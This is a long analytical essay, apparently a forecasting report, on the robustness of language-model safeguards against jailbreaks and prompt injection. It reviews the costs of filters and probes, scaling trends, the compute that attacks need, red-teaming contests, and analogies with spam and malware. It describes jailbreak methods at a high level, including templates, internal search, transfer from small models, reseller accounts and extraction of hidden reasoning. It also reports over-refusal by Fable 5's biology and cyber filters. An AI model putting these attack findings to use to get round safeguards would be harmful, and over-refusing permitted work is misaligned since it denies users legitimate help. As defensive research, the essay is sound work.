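The reduction in computation is the best supported of the gains. It is measured against the previous generation. If that generation added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final version adds less than 1%.

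The gain in robustness is less certain. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks revealed only one high-risk weakness in the final version. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could explain the difference. A real improvement is more likely because the results for all three newer systems differ in the same direction.

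Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version also depends on a strict standard, since the jailbreak had to work on all eight questions. Testers found one weakness, which produced answers to at least six of them, enough to count as universal by the usual definition. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

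### Why did the filters become so cheap?

Most of the savings come from running compute-intensive filters less. The final version starts with an activation probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already produced the numbers, the probe needs almost no extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

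In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger filter, and the system combined both scores to make the final decision. The probe and the larger filter made less similar errors than two language-model filters did, so combining them stopped more attacks. The probe is therefore closer to the independent column in the example of layered checks, though Anthropic trained it on much the same examples as the other filters, so they may still miss some of the same attacks.

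Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probe made no more errors than a language-model monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

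Long prompts caused trouble for probes that average their scores over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens and a positive score means danger. If 20 tokens score +5 and the rest −1, the average is −0.99, so the probe will miss the dangerous part. Training on long prompts helps, but it was more than ten times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that use the highest scores, or the highest average over a short stretch of text.

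These probes run in Google's products, but they did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They make it affordable to check all traffic for ordinary misuse, which is useful even if an expert can still get past them.

### Teaching the model to judge for itself

OpenAI has also trained models to reason about its safety rules before answering, as described in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024). The researchers first gave a model the rules and had it write out its reasoning on sample requests. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting examples, so that it learned to recall and apply the rules by itself. Further training rewarded answers that followed the rules. The trained models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests, but the reasoning takes time and computing power.

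A year later, OpenAI moved from having models either answer or refuse each request to an approach called safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. For example, when someone asks about mixing cleaning products, it can say which ones to keep apart and what to do after an accident, but leave out how to produce more toxic gas.

The training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and a safe partial answer gets 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the partial answer.

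A model trained to judge mainly what its answer would enable relies less on the user's apparent intentions, so an attacker gains less by posing as a teacher. A mistake may also do less harm, because the model has learned to leave out the most dangerous details even when it decides to help. But a user may still combine several safe partial answers into an unsafe whole.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

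Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals a day on a service with 100 million daily requests. If 100 of the day's requests came from people trying to make weapons, and the filter caught them all, 499 of every 500 refusals would still affect harmless users.

Anthropic accepted a much higher rate for its most capable public model, Fable 5, whose safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This rate counts sessions rather than requests, but that doesn't explain the gap. If a session has 20 requests, a filter that refuses 0.05% of requests will affect only about 1% of sessions. Fable 5's filters also covered cybersecurity, and Anthropic had set them to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner.

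Much of the burden fell on biology users. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the change, mainly among people who wanted to understand a symptom, a lab result or a school subject. The filters still block much work in virology and toxicology, including some that is valuable. For example, developing a live vaccine can require growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

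The cybersecurity filters also hinder people doing unrelated work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as one of two configurations of the same model. The other, Mythos 5.1, has fewer safeguards, so the difference between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. According to paddo, the difference was 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

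Independent testers had similar trouble with the original Fable 5, which refused some of their prompts and sent others to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a fallback rate of 100% on one programming benchmark. Fallbacks are also a problem for forecasters, because a test may measure a different model from the one named in the results.

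Anthropic offers professionals verified access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply for Mythos. This helps a hospital laboratory or a large security firm more than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software. It also gives thieves a reason to target verified accounts, so Anthropic still has to review accounts.

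### Why do wide margins suit biology better?

A filter has to decide how suspicious a request must be before it blocks it. Suppose that answering one dangerous request does *H* times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Blocking then does less expected harm than answering whenever the probability that the request is dangerous is above

1 / (1 + *H*).

If *H* is a million for a question about pathogens, the filter should block requests with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. If *H* is a thousand for a question about software flaws, the threshold is about one in a thousand. These values are illustrative, but the worst biological misuse could kill many thousands of people, while companies can often limit the damage from a cyberattack by repairing the flaw and restoring their data.

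The number of innocent people whose requests resemble harmful ones matters too. Few users need detailed help with growing a pathogen, so a developer can block the whole subject and offer verified access to the scientists who do. Such overlap is much more common in cybersecurity. A criminal and the owner of a website may both ask a model to find the weakness in the same code, and a programmer fixing an ordinary bug may ask for nearly the same thing. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse for their study partly because harmful requests look so much like defensive work and everyday programming.

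A wide safety margin in cybersecurity therefore blocks more useful work, including repairs that would make attacks less harmful, while a narrow one makes it easier for attackers to pass as defenders. Filters can still work very well against a known attack. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic also widened the safety margin.

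This difference may help explain why the UK AI Security Institute found biological safeguards harder to break than others. If so, part of the progress in biology came from a feature of the subject that developers can't reproduce in cybersecurity by training better filters.

### What does the release pause reveal?

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei wrote that the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to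 address security*).

The pause applies to the general release of new models. It doesn't withdraw existing ones such as Fable 5.2, and the passage gives no end date. Johnson's article partly merges the pause with another decision in the same essay, to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

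Gleave thinks defence now has the advantage, but a developer whose model withstood all of FAR.AI's fixed attacks considers its own filters inadequate for future models. These judgments can both be right, because the same filter failure does more harm on a more capable model.

Postponing a launch costs a company money, so the delay is better evidence of real doubt than a statement that no safeguard is perfect. But Anthropic had a reason to publicise the delay, since the essay calls for laws to slow the development of frontier AI. The passage gives no number for the required standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the filters fell.

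Like Anthropic, OpenAI has held a model back. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Those concerns may not have involved jailbreaks.

A release pause prevents public misuse of the new model completely, but it also denies the model to every harmless user.

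## Does robustness grow with model size and computing power?

The length of release pauses like Anthropic's would be easier to predict if models became more robust simply because developers made them larger or used more computing power. Scaling up has improved language models at many other tasks, but the results for robustness are mixed. Computing power helps defenders who use it to train against attacks, but it also helps attackers. In the most direct comparison so far, attackers needed to increase their computing power more slowly than defenders did.

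### How researchers fit a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and record each model's loss, a measure of its error on test examples. They then choose the constants that make the formula best match the results, and use it to estimate the loss of models they can't afford to train.

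Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every doubling of scale has the same proportional effect. If the loss is proportional to *N*^−0.3, where *N* is the number of parameters, doubling the model's size cuts the loss by 19%, whether the model starts with ten million parameters or ten billion. Many formulas also include a floor, which is the loss that remains at any scale.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

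L = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β.

*D* is the number of training images, E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants. The training images were synthetic, so the team let E and B depend on how realistic the images were. It trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images each. The team estimated the main constants from forty runs with the best image generator, and the effect of image quality from runs with three poorer sets of images. The formula then accurately predicted the loss on two other sets not used in the fit.

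Training the image network took about 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, with *D* counted in tokens. The image figure is much higher because the network uses each parameter at many positions in a picture and adversarial training attacks every image in ten steps before learning from it.

### A plateau near 90%

The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computing power used to train it. With the same computing power, a network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. The team then set the 2024 record of 73.7% by using more computing power.

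Further gains appear to require far more computing power. According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The record network took just over 10²¹ operations, so the remaining 16 points would need almost a billion times as much computing, a gain of less than two points for each tenfold increase.

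The 10³⁰ figure extrapolates far beyond the data. It is about four billion times the size of the largest run in the fit, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the team's own estimate. The record network used about five times as many operations as that run. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. For one set of images, the team also fitted a simple power law without a floor, which predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The formula with a floor puts the lowest possible loss on the same images at 0.56. At most one of these formulas can be right, and nobody has trained a network large enough to test them.

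The team estimates that people would score 90.5%, which supports the idea of a limit. Three team members classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network and got about 64% right on average. The estimate assumes they would also have recognised every image the network got right. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.3%.

The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed what their labels said. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score to 79.5% and the people's to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Bad images can explain why a perfect score is impossible, but not why the network does worse than people.

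McDonald, Lei and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the scaling laws, still described robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025). Scaling has improved robustness more on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 network with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, that reached 71% robust accuracy, more than ten points above earlier work. The slow progress predicted for CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't apply to every dataset.

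### What happens when both sides spend more?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI ran a similar study on language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam and deciding whether a film review is positive. They also tested whether safety-trained Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text.

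Size alone gave uneven protection. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When models had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger models did refuse harmful requests more reliably under attack, probably because of their safety training.

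Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but used more computing power in total. They were also more robust than smaller models when the added string was near the end of the text instead of at the very end, where it had been in training. But no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

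Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from adversarial training, but their detailed results are less consistent. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it. The better evidence for their conclusion is that large models remained robust to moderate changes in the attack.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing an attacker needed for a 2% success rate on the spam task against the computing the defender had spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope *s* means that

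attacker's computing = constant × (defender's computing)^*s*.

For every model size, the slope was below 1. The table shows what different slopes would mean. The values are illustrative.

| Slope | Attacker's cost after the defender doubles spending | Increase in defender's spending that makes attacks 100 times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 316 times |
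| 1.0 | 2 times | 100 times |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 46 times |

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and both sides double their computing. The attacker now needs only 1.4 times as much computing as before to reach a 2% success rate but has twice as much, so the success rate rises above 2%. To prevent that, the defender would have to quadruple its computing each time the attacker doubled its own.

Defence can still work at a slope below 1, because a large developer can afford far more than most attackers. In one set of results, adversarial training cut the success rate of one attack on spam from 50% to below 10%, using only 0.001% of the computing that had gone into the model's original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $1,000. Raising the defender's spending a thousandfold, to 1% of the original training cost, would make attacks 32 times as expensive at a slope of 0.5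 and 250 times as expensive at 0.8, if the line stayed straight that far.

Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. In their plot, larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favour, even though the slopes stayed below 1. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing than defending it. But the plot covers one simple task, and the slope was worse for defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training. Attackers can choose their attack, so the forecast of a defender's advantage is much less certain than the finding that attackers currently gain when both sides double their computing.

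### How much computing does a jailbreak take?

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation attackers need to jailbreak chat models. They added up the operations used by the target, by any model that helped the attacker, and by the judge that checked the answers. Their main measure is the average computation used per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

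The table compares two Qwen2.5 models that differ in size by a factor of about 15. Computing is in trillions of operations.

| Type of attack | Smaller model | Larger model | Increase | Success within ten steps, smaller to larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internals | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% to 73% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% to 97% |
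| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% to 94% |

Most of the 20-fold increase arises because each step of the search takes roughly 15 times as much computing on the larger model. Succeeding on half of the requests took only slightly more steps. The larger model did show some added resistance, since the success rate fell from 99% to 73%. But an attacker would choose templates for either model, so the relevant increase is 2.8-fold.

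Even the larger figures are small in practice. The internal search took at most ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. An attacker can also run the search on a small model and try the results on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this worked on 15% of requests to a model with 8 billion parameters and searching for longer didn't help.

Changes in training affected robustness about as much as size did. Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, became easier to jailbreak with each successive stage of training. After the model was trained on examples of good answers, templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten steps. Training on people's preferences between answers raised this to 67%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 90%. The computing power needed to succeed on half of the requests fell by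 half. A developer can therefore make a model less robust while improving it in other ways.

Special safety training on a smaller Qwen3 model made template and rewriting attacks somewhat less effective, but the success rate of the internal search rose from 36% to 67%. Breaking the resulting model took about five times as much computing power for harassment as for cybercrime.

These experiments did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence or models with more than 8 billion parameters. Computing is also only part of the cost of jailbreaking a commercial service, and expert time and banned accounts may cost an attacker more. The increases with model size are therefore more useful than the absolute figures.

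### Does longer reasoning help?

Developers can also use more computing power per answer by letting a model reason in writing for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

Robustness often grew when models reasoned for longer on tasks with a clear right answer. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to make it give another answer. The attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Results were similar when a web page contained instructions to output a particular word.

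An automated attacker that kept rewording harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to the grading. Some of the reworded questions had legitimate uses, so answering them may not have broken OpenAI's rules even though the grader counted the answers as harmful. That would make the result less alarming, but it also points to a limit on reasoning as a defence. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but may not help it decide whether a question about chemistry is innocent.

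Forty human testers had more trouble, needing an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest reasoning setting, around 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so if every attempt at a given setting had the same chance of working, the 95% confidence interval for the increase from lowest to highest would run from 1.1-fold to 3.9-fold. A doubling is useful but small compared with the more than 200-fold difference FAR.AI found between the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and that of jailbreaking the strongest models.

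*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open-source models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens and found a similar pattern. With the longest reasoning, one model ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

They also found that long reasoning can be a weakness if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something the attacker wants. The chance of at least one leak is 1% over 100 tokens but 80% over 16,000. In the experiments, as the reasoning got longer, the share of harmful requests for which it stayed safe fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Many companies hide the full reasoning from users, which removes most of this risk. Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract it anyway, and that a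 model that uses tools while reasoning may take a harmful action before giving its final answer.

Robustness training may determine how much a model gains from reasoning. OpenAI's model misclassified 46% of a set of attacked images with little reasoning and still misclassified 39% with the most. McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack that has already corrupted its representation of the input. They tested three models that read images, adding an instruction to ignore text planted in the image. The instruction made the attack much harder against the model with the most adversarial training but didn't help the model with none. If this also holds for text, developers can't substitute longer reasoning for training against attacks.

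### Are more capable models harder to break?

A larger model usually knows more and follows instructions better, which might help it recognise an attack. But capability and robustness were only weakly linked in two public contests run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers the spring 2025 contest, found that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different levels of robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but showed no matching gain in robustness. Newer models were not consistently harder to break. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

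*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that tested 13 models for vulnerability to prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between these rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, so differences in scores account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success (r² ≈ 0.10).

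With only 13 models, that estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong benefit from capability or with none. Differences between developers are easier to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

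Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much stronger link when language models were the attackers. They removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models and used them to jailbreak 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The fitted curve explained 83% of the variation between targets after the team excluded four early Llama models.

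Part of the difference between 83% and 10% probably comes from the choice of models. Panfilov and colleagues included targets with as few as a billion parameters alongside leading systems, and such a wide range makes the effect of capability easier to detect. The models in the contest were much closer in capability. The attackers also differed, since contestants can learn from every successful attack and try it on other models.

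The four Llama models were far more robust than their capability predicted. Meta had trained Llama 2 so cautiously that it sometimes refused harmless requests, and later Llama models did not keep this advantage. Heavy safety training can therefore matter more than capability, at least when a developer accepts some unnecessary refusals.

### Will human attackers fall behind?

Panfilov and colleagues used their results to predict how well a person would do against future models. Their formula converts the attacker's score *a* and the target's score *t* into log-odds, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)):

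logit(attack success) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79.

They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The prediction is very sensitive to MMLU-Pro scores near the top of the scale. An increase from 95% to 99% cuts predicted success about 16-fold, yet a few badly written test questions could hide a difference of four points. MMLU-Pro also doesn't measure skill at jailbreaking. Among the attacking models, success correlated most strongly with scores on social-science subjects such as psychology, which may reflect an ability to persuade.

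Experts have remained effective so far, as the UK AI Security Institute showed with its cyber jailbreaks of OpenAI's 2026 models. Its testers had inside information, but the formula does not account for expertise or information.

The formula also assumes a fixed human attacker, but real attackers can use AI. If the best open-weight model stays about the same distance behind the best target in capability, the formula predicts a steady success rate instead of a falling one. A newly released open-weight model could make existing services easier to attack, because their capability stays the same while the attacker's improves.

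### How far can the trends be extended?

The most consistent trend is that attackers who try harder succeed more often. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no general sign of levelling off after thousands of attempts. It seems reasonable to extrapolate this trend to about ten times as much attacker effort if the model stays the same. The trend may end sooner for a commercial service, since the company can block a technique or ban the account.

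Gains from adversarial training are predictable over a similar range if the attack is close to those used in training. A forecaster could reasonably assume that ten times as much training will increase the computing power a familiar attack needs, though probably by less than ten times. New kinds of attack fall outside the trend. For example, every Pythia model failed against an attack string placed at the beginning of the text.

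Before anyone has attacked a new model, its developer's record is a better guide to its jailbreak resistance than its parameter count or test scores. Even that record can mislead. For example, FAR.AI's random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for the older Grok 4.3.

Scaling laws also assume that methods stay the same. The fit for CIFAR-10 describes one family of networks and one way of training them, so it can't predict what a better method would achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues think progress will have to come from more efficient training and better network designs, because scaling up the current approach is impractical.

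## Which of these histories do language models most resemble?

Trends in computing power hold only while attackers and defenders keep the same methods, and in a long contest both change them. Spammers, malware authors and their opponents changed methods many times, so their histories show where such a contest can settle. Bulk spam and mass-market malware reached state 3, in which attacks still work but require enough resources that successful ones are rare. But intruders who choose their victims still get past malware detectors with modest resources, and the contest over image classifiers never settled. A forecaster therefore has to ask which features of a contest shaped its outcome, and whether language models share them.

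The table compares eight features. The last column describes models that a company runs on its own servers, except where it mentions open-weight models.

| Feature | Image classifiers (standard test) | Bulk email spam | Malware | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Each colour value, by about 3% | Wording, links and sender | Anything, if the program still works | Any text, over many turns |
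| Must the harmful content stay coherent? | No | Yes, it has to persuade a reader | Yes, it has to run | Yes for a long project, less so for one question |
| Feedback to the attacker | Full access to the model | Test messages to the attacker's own accounts | Private tests against purchased products | Answers and refusals, at the risk of a ban |
| Speed of repair | No repair during the test | Often within hours | Often within days | Quick for filters, slow for the main model |
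| Harm from one failure | None | A few seconds of a reader's time | Up to all of a company's files | From an insult to help with a weapon |
| Identity and account costs | None | Sender reputation, which takes time to build | Low outside app stores | Accounts, which resellers can replace |
| What attackers earn | Nothing | A few dollars per million messages | About $814 million in ransoms in 2024 | Criminal profits, or no money at all |
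| Can the attacker download the defended system? | Yes | No | Usually | No for hosted models, yes for open-weight ones |

### What the attacker has to deliver

Jailbreakers have more freedom than any other attacker in the table, but spammers and malware authors have nearly as much, and defenders still contained their bulk attacks. They managed this partly because those attackers have to deliver something that works. Graham called the message the spammer's Achilles heel, because a spammer can disguise everything else but must still get a sales pitch to the reader. Malware has to run on the victim's computer. A jailbreak has to produce a usable answer, which the developer can check however strange the request was. In this respect jailbreaks are much closer to spam and malware than to adversarial images, which only have to get the wrong label.

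Repeated attempts help jailbreakers, as they helped spammers. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested four defences on two models and found that attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could try again. On one model, Qwen, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the responses. Limiting the number of attempts may therefore protect a service more than hiding information does, but a company can enforce the limit only if new accounts are hard to get.

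Chatbot accounts are currently easy to get. Graham observed in *Stopping Spam* (2003) that spammers expected providers to close their accounts and kept new ones ready. Gleave describes a similar problem for chatbots in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026). Anthropic bars people in China from opening Claude accounts, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one, because resellers supply them. Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the latest model, so that an early ban costs the user money. Email providers got further by tracking the reputation of domains and servers. AI companies could do something similar with accounts, but they may not know who is behind a request that arrives through a reseller.

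Fixing jailbreaks more closely resembles the antivirus business. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but Gleave says developers can retrain the filters around it very cheaply. A jailbreak may keep working for a while if an attacker uses it sparingly, but heavy use will probably expose it and lead to a fix.

The company also has to hear about the jailbreak. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper report in their article on disclosure that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. For ordinary software, the CERT Coordination Center has passed reports of security flaws to vendors since 1988.

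### Harm and profit

Spam filters could miss some spam without doing much harm. Graham judged that losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad for most users as receiving spam, so it made sense to let doubtful messages through. With dangerous biology, answering a harmful request can do far more harm than refusing a legitimate one. Malware detection is a closer match, since one missed attack can cripple a company, but a biological weapon could do much more damage.

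The three histories are least helpful for judging what attackers gain. Filters made bulk spam less profitable, and higher jailbreak costs could also discourage criminals who want a model's help with small frauds. But a gang that expects $129,000 from one fraud, the average loss in the FBI's complaints, can afford a jailbreak at $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the strongest models. Some attackers don't work for profit. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons. Such a group may lack the money or skill for a more expensive jailbreak, but it doesn't need to make a profit from one, as a spammer would.

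Like an email provider, a company that hosts its own model can watch its traffic and change its filters at any time. The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out. An open-weight model is much like a classifier in the CIFAR-10 test, because the attacker has its internals and unlimited attempts.

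### The case for pessimism

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote all four studies in the count of 44 defences, thinks language models may repeat the history of image classifiers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk at the Vienna Alignment Workshop in July 2024, Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. An attacker can still make a classifier confuse a cat with guacamole, though a five-year-old can tell them apart.

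Carlini used a defence from a leading security conference to show how poor the testing had been. The defended network classified 92% of unaltered images correctly. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested that the attack was changing the images in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

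Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models make adversarial problems harder. They say that jailbreaks are harder to define than adversarial images because "harmful" has no formal definition and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. It is even unclear what counts as a successful attack. If a user pastes in dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

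They also consider jailbreaks harder to solve. Because the best attacks on language models often come from people, a defender can't automatically generate the worst cases to train against.

The difficulty of evaluating defences raises the most direct doubts about claims of progress. If a defence blocks answers using the same language model that testers use as a judge, it will get a perfect score while missing every harmful answer the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) adds that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results.

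For the ICML conference in 2026, Rando and colleagues gave their paper a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The 2025 abstract warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". The new abstract changes "may fail" to "may be failing", which moves the concern from the future to the present, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

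The new title goes further than the argument in the 2025 version, where Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Carlini's description of the image record as a plateau is also slightly too strong, since the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost eight points between 2020 and 2024. AI agents can now improve attacks on language models automatically, which makes honest testing easier but also helps attackers.

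### The case for optimism

Gleave shared this pessimism for most of a decade. According to FAR.AI's 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, no machine learning system for a non-trivial task was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), Gleave still called jailbreaks "far from a solved problem". At Carlini's talk that year, Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, because there are far fewer ways to change a prompt than an image. But Carlini could judge an image defence in two days and thought nobody knew how to do that for a language model.

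By 2026 Gleave had concluded that, "with the right technologies", defence has the advantage, at least against attackers who want detailed help over many exchanges. An attack on an image classifier only has to flip one label, whereas an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs a language model to understand a harmful aim and work towards it for thousands of tokens. The attack fails if the model or a monitor detects and stops it at any point along the way.

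Gleave has also found that a jailbroken model usually still describes the harmful task openly in its written reasoning. If a developer could have only one safeguard, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer. Gleave's second choice would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which also gives the monitor more to read. Gleave warns that different safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, so a few strong ones are better than many weak ones.

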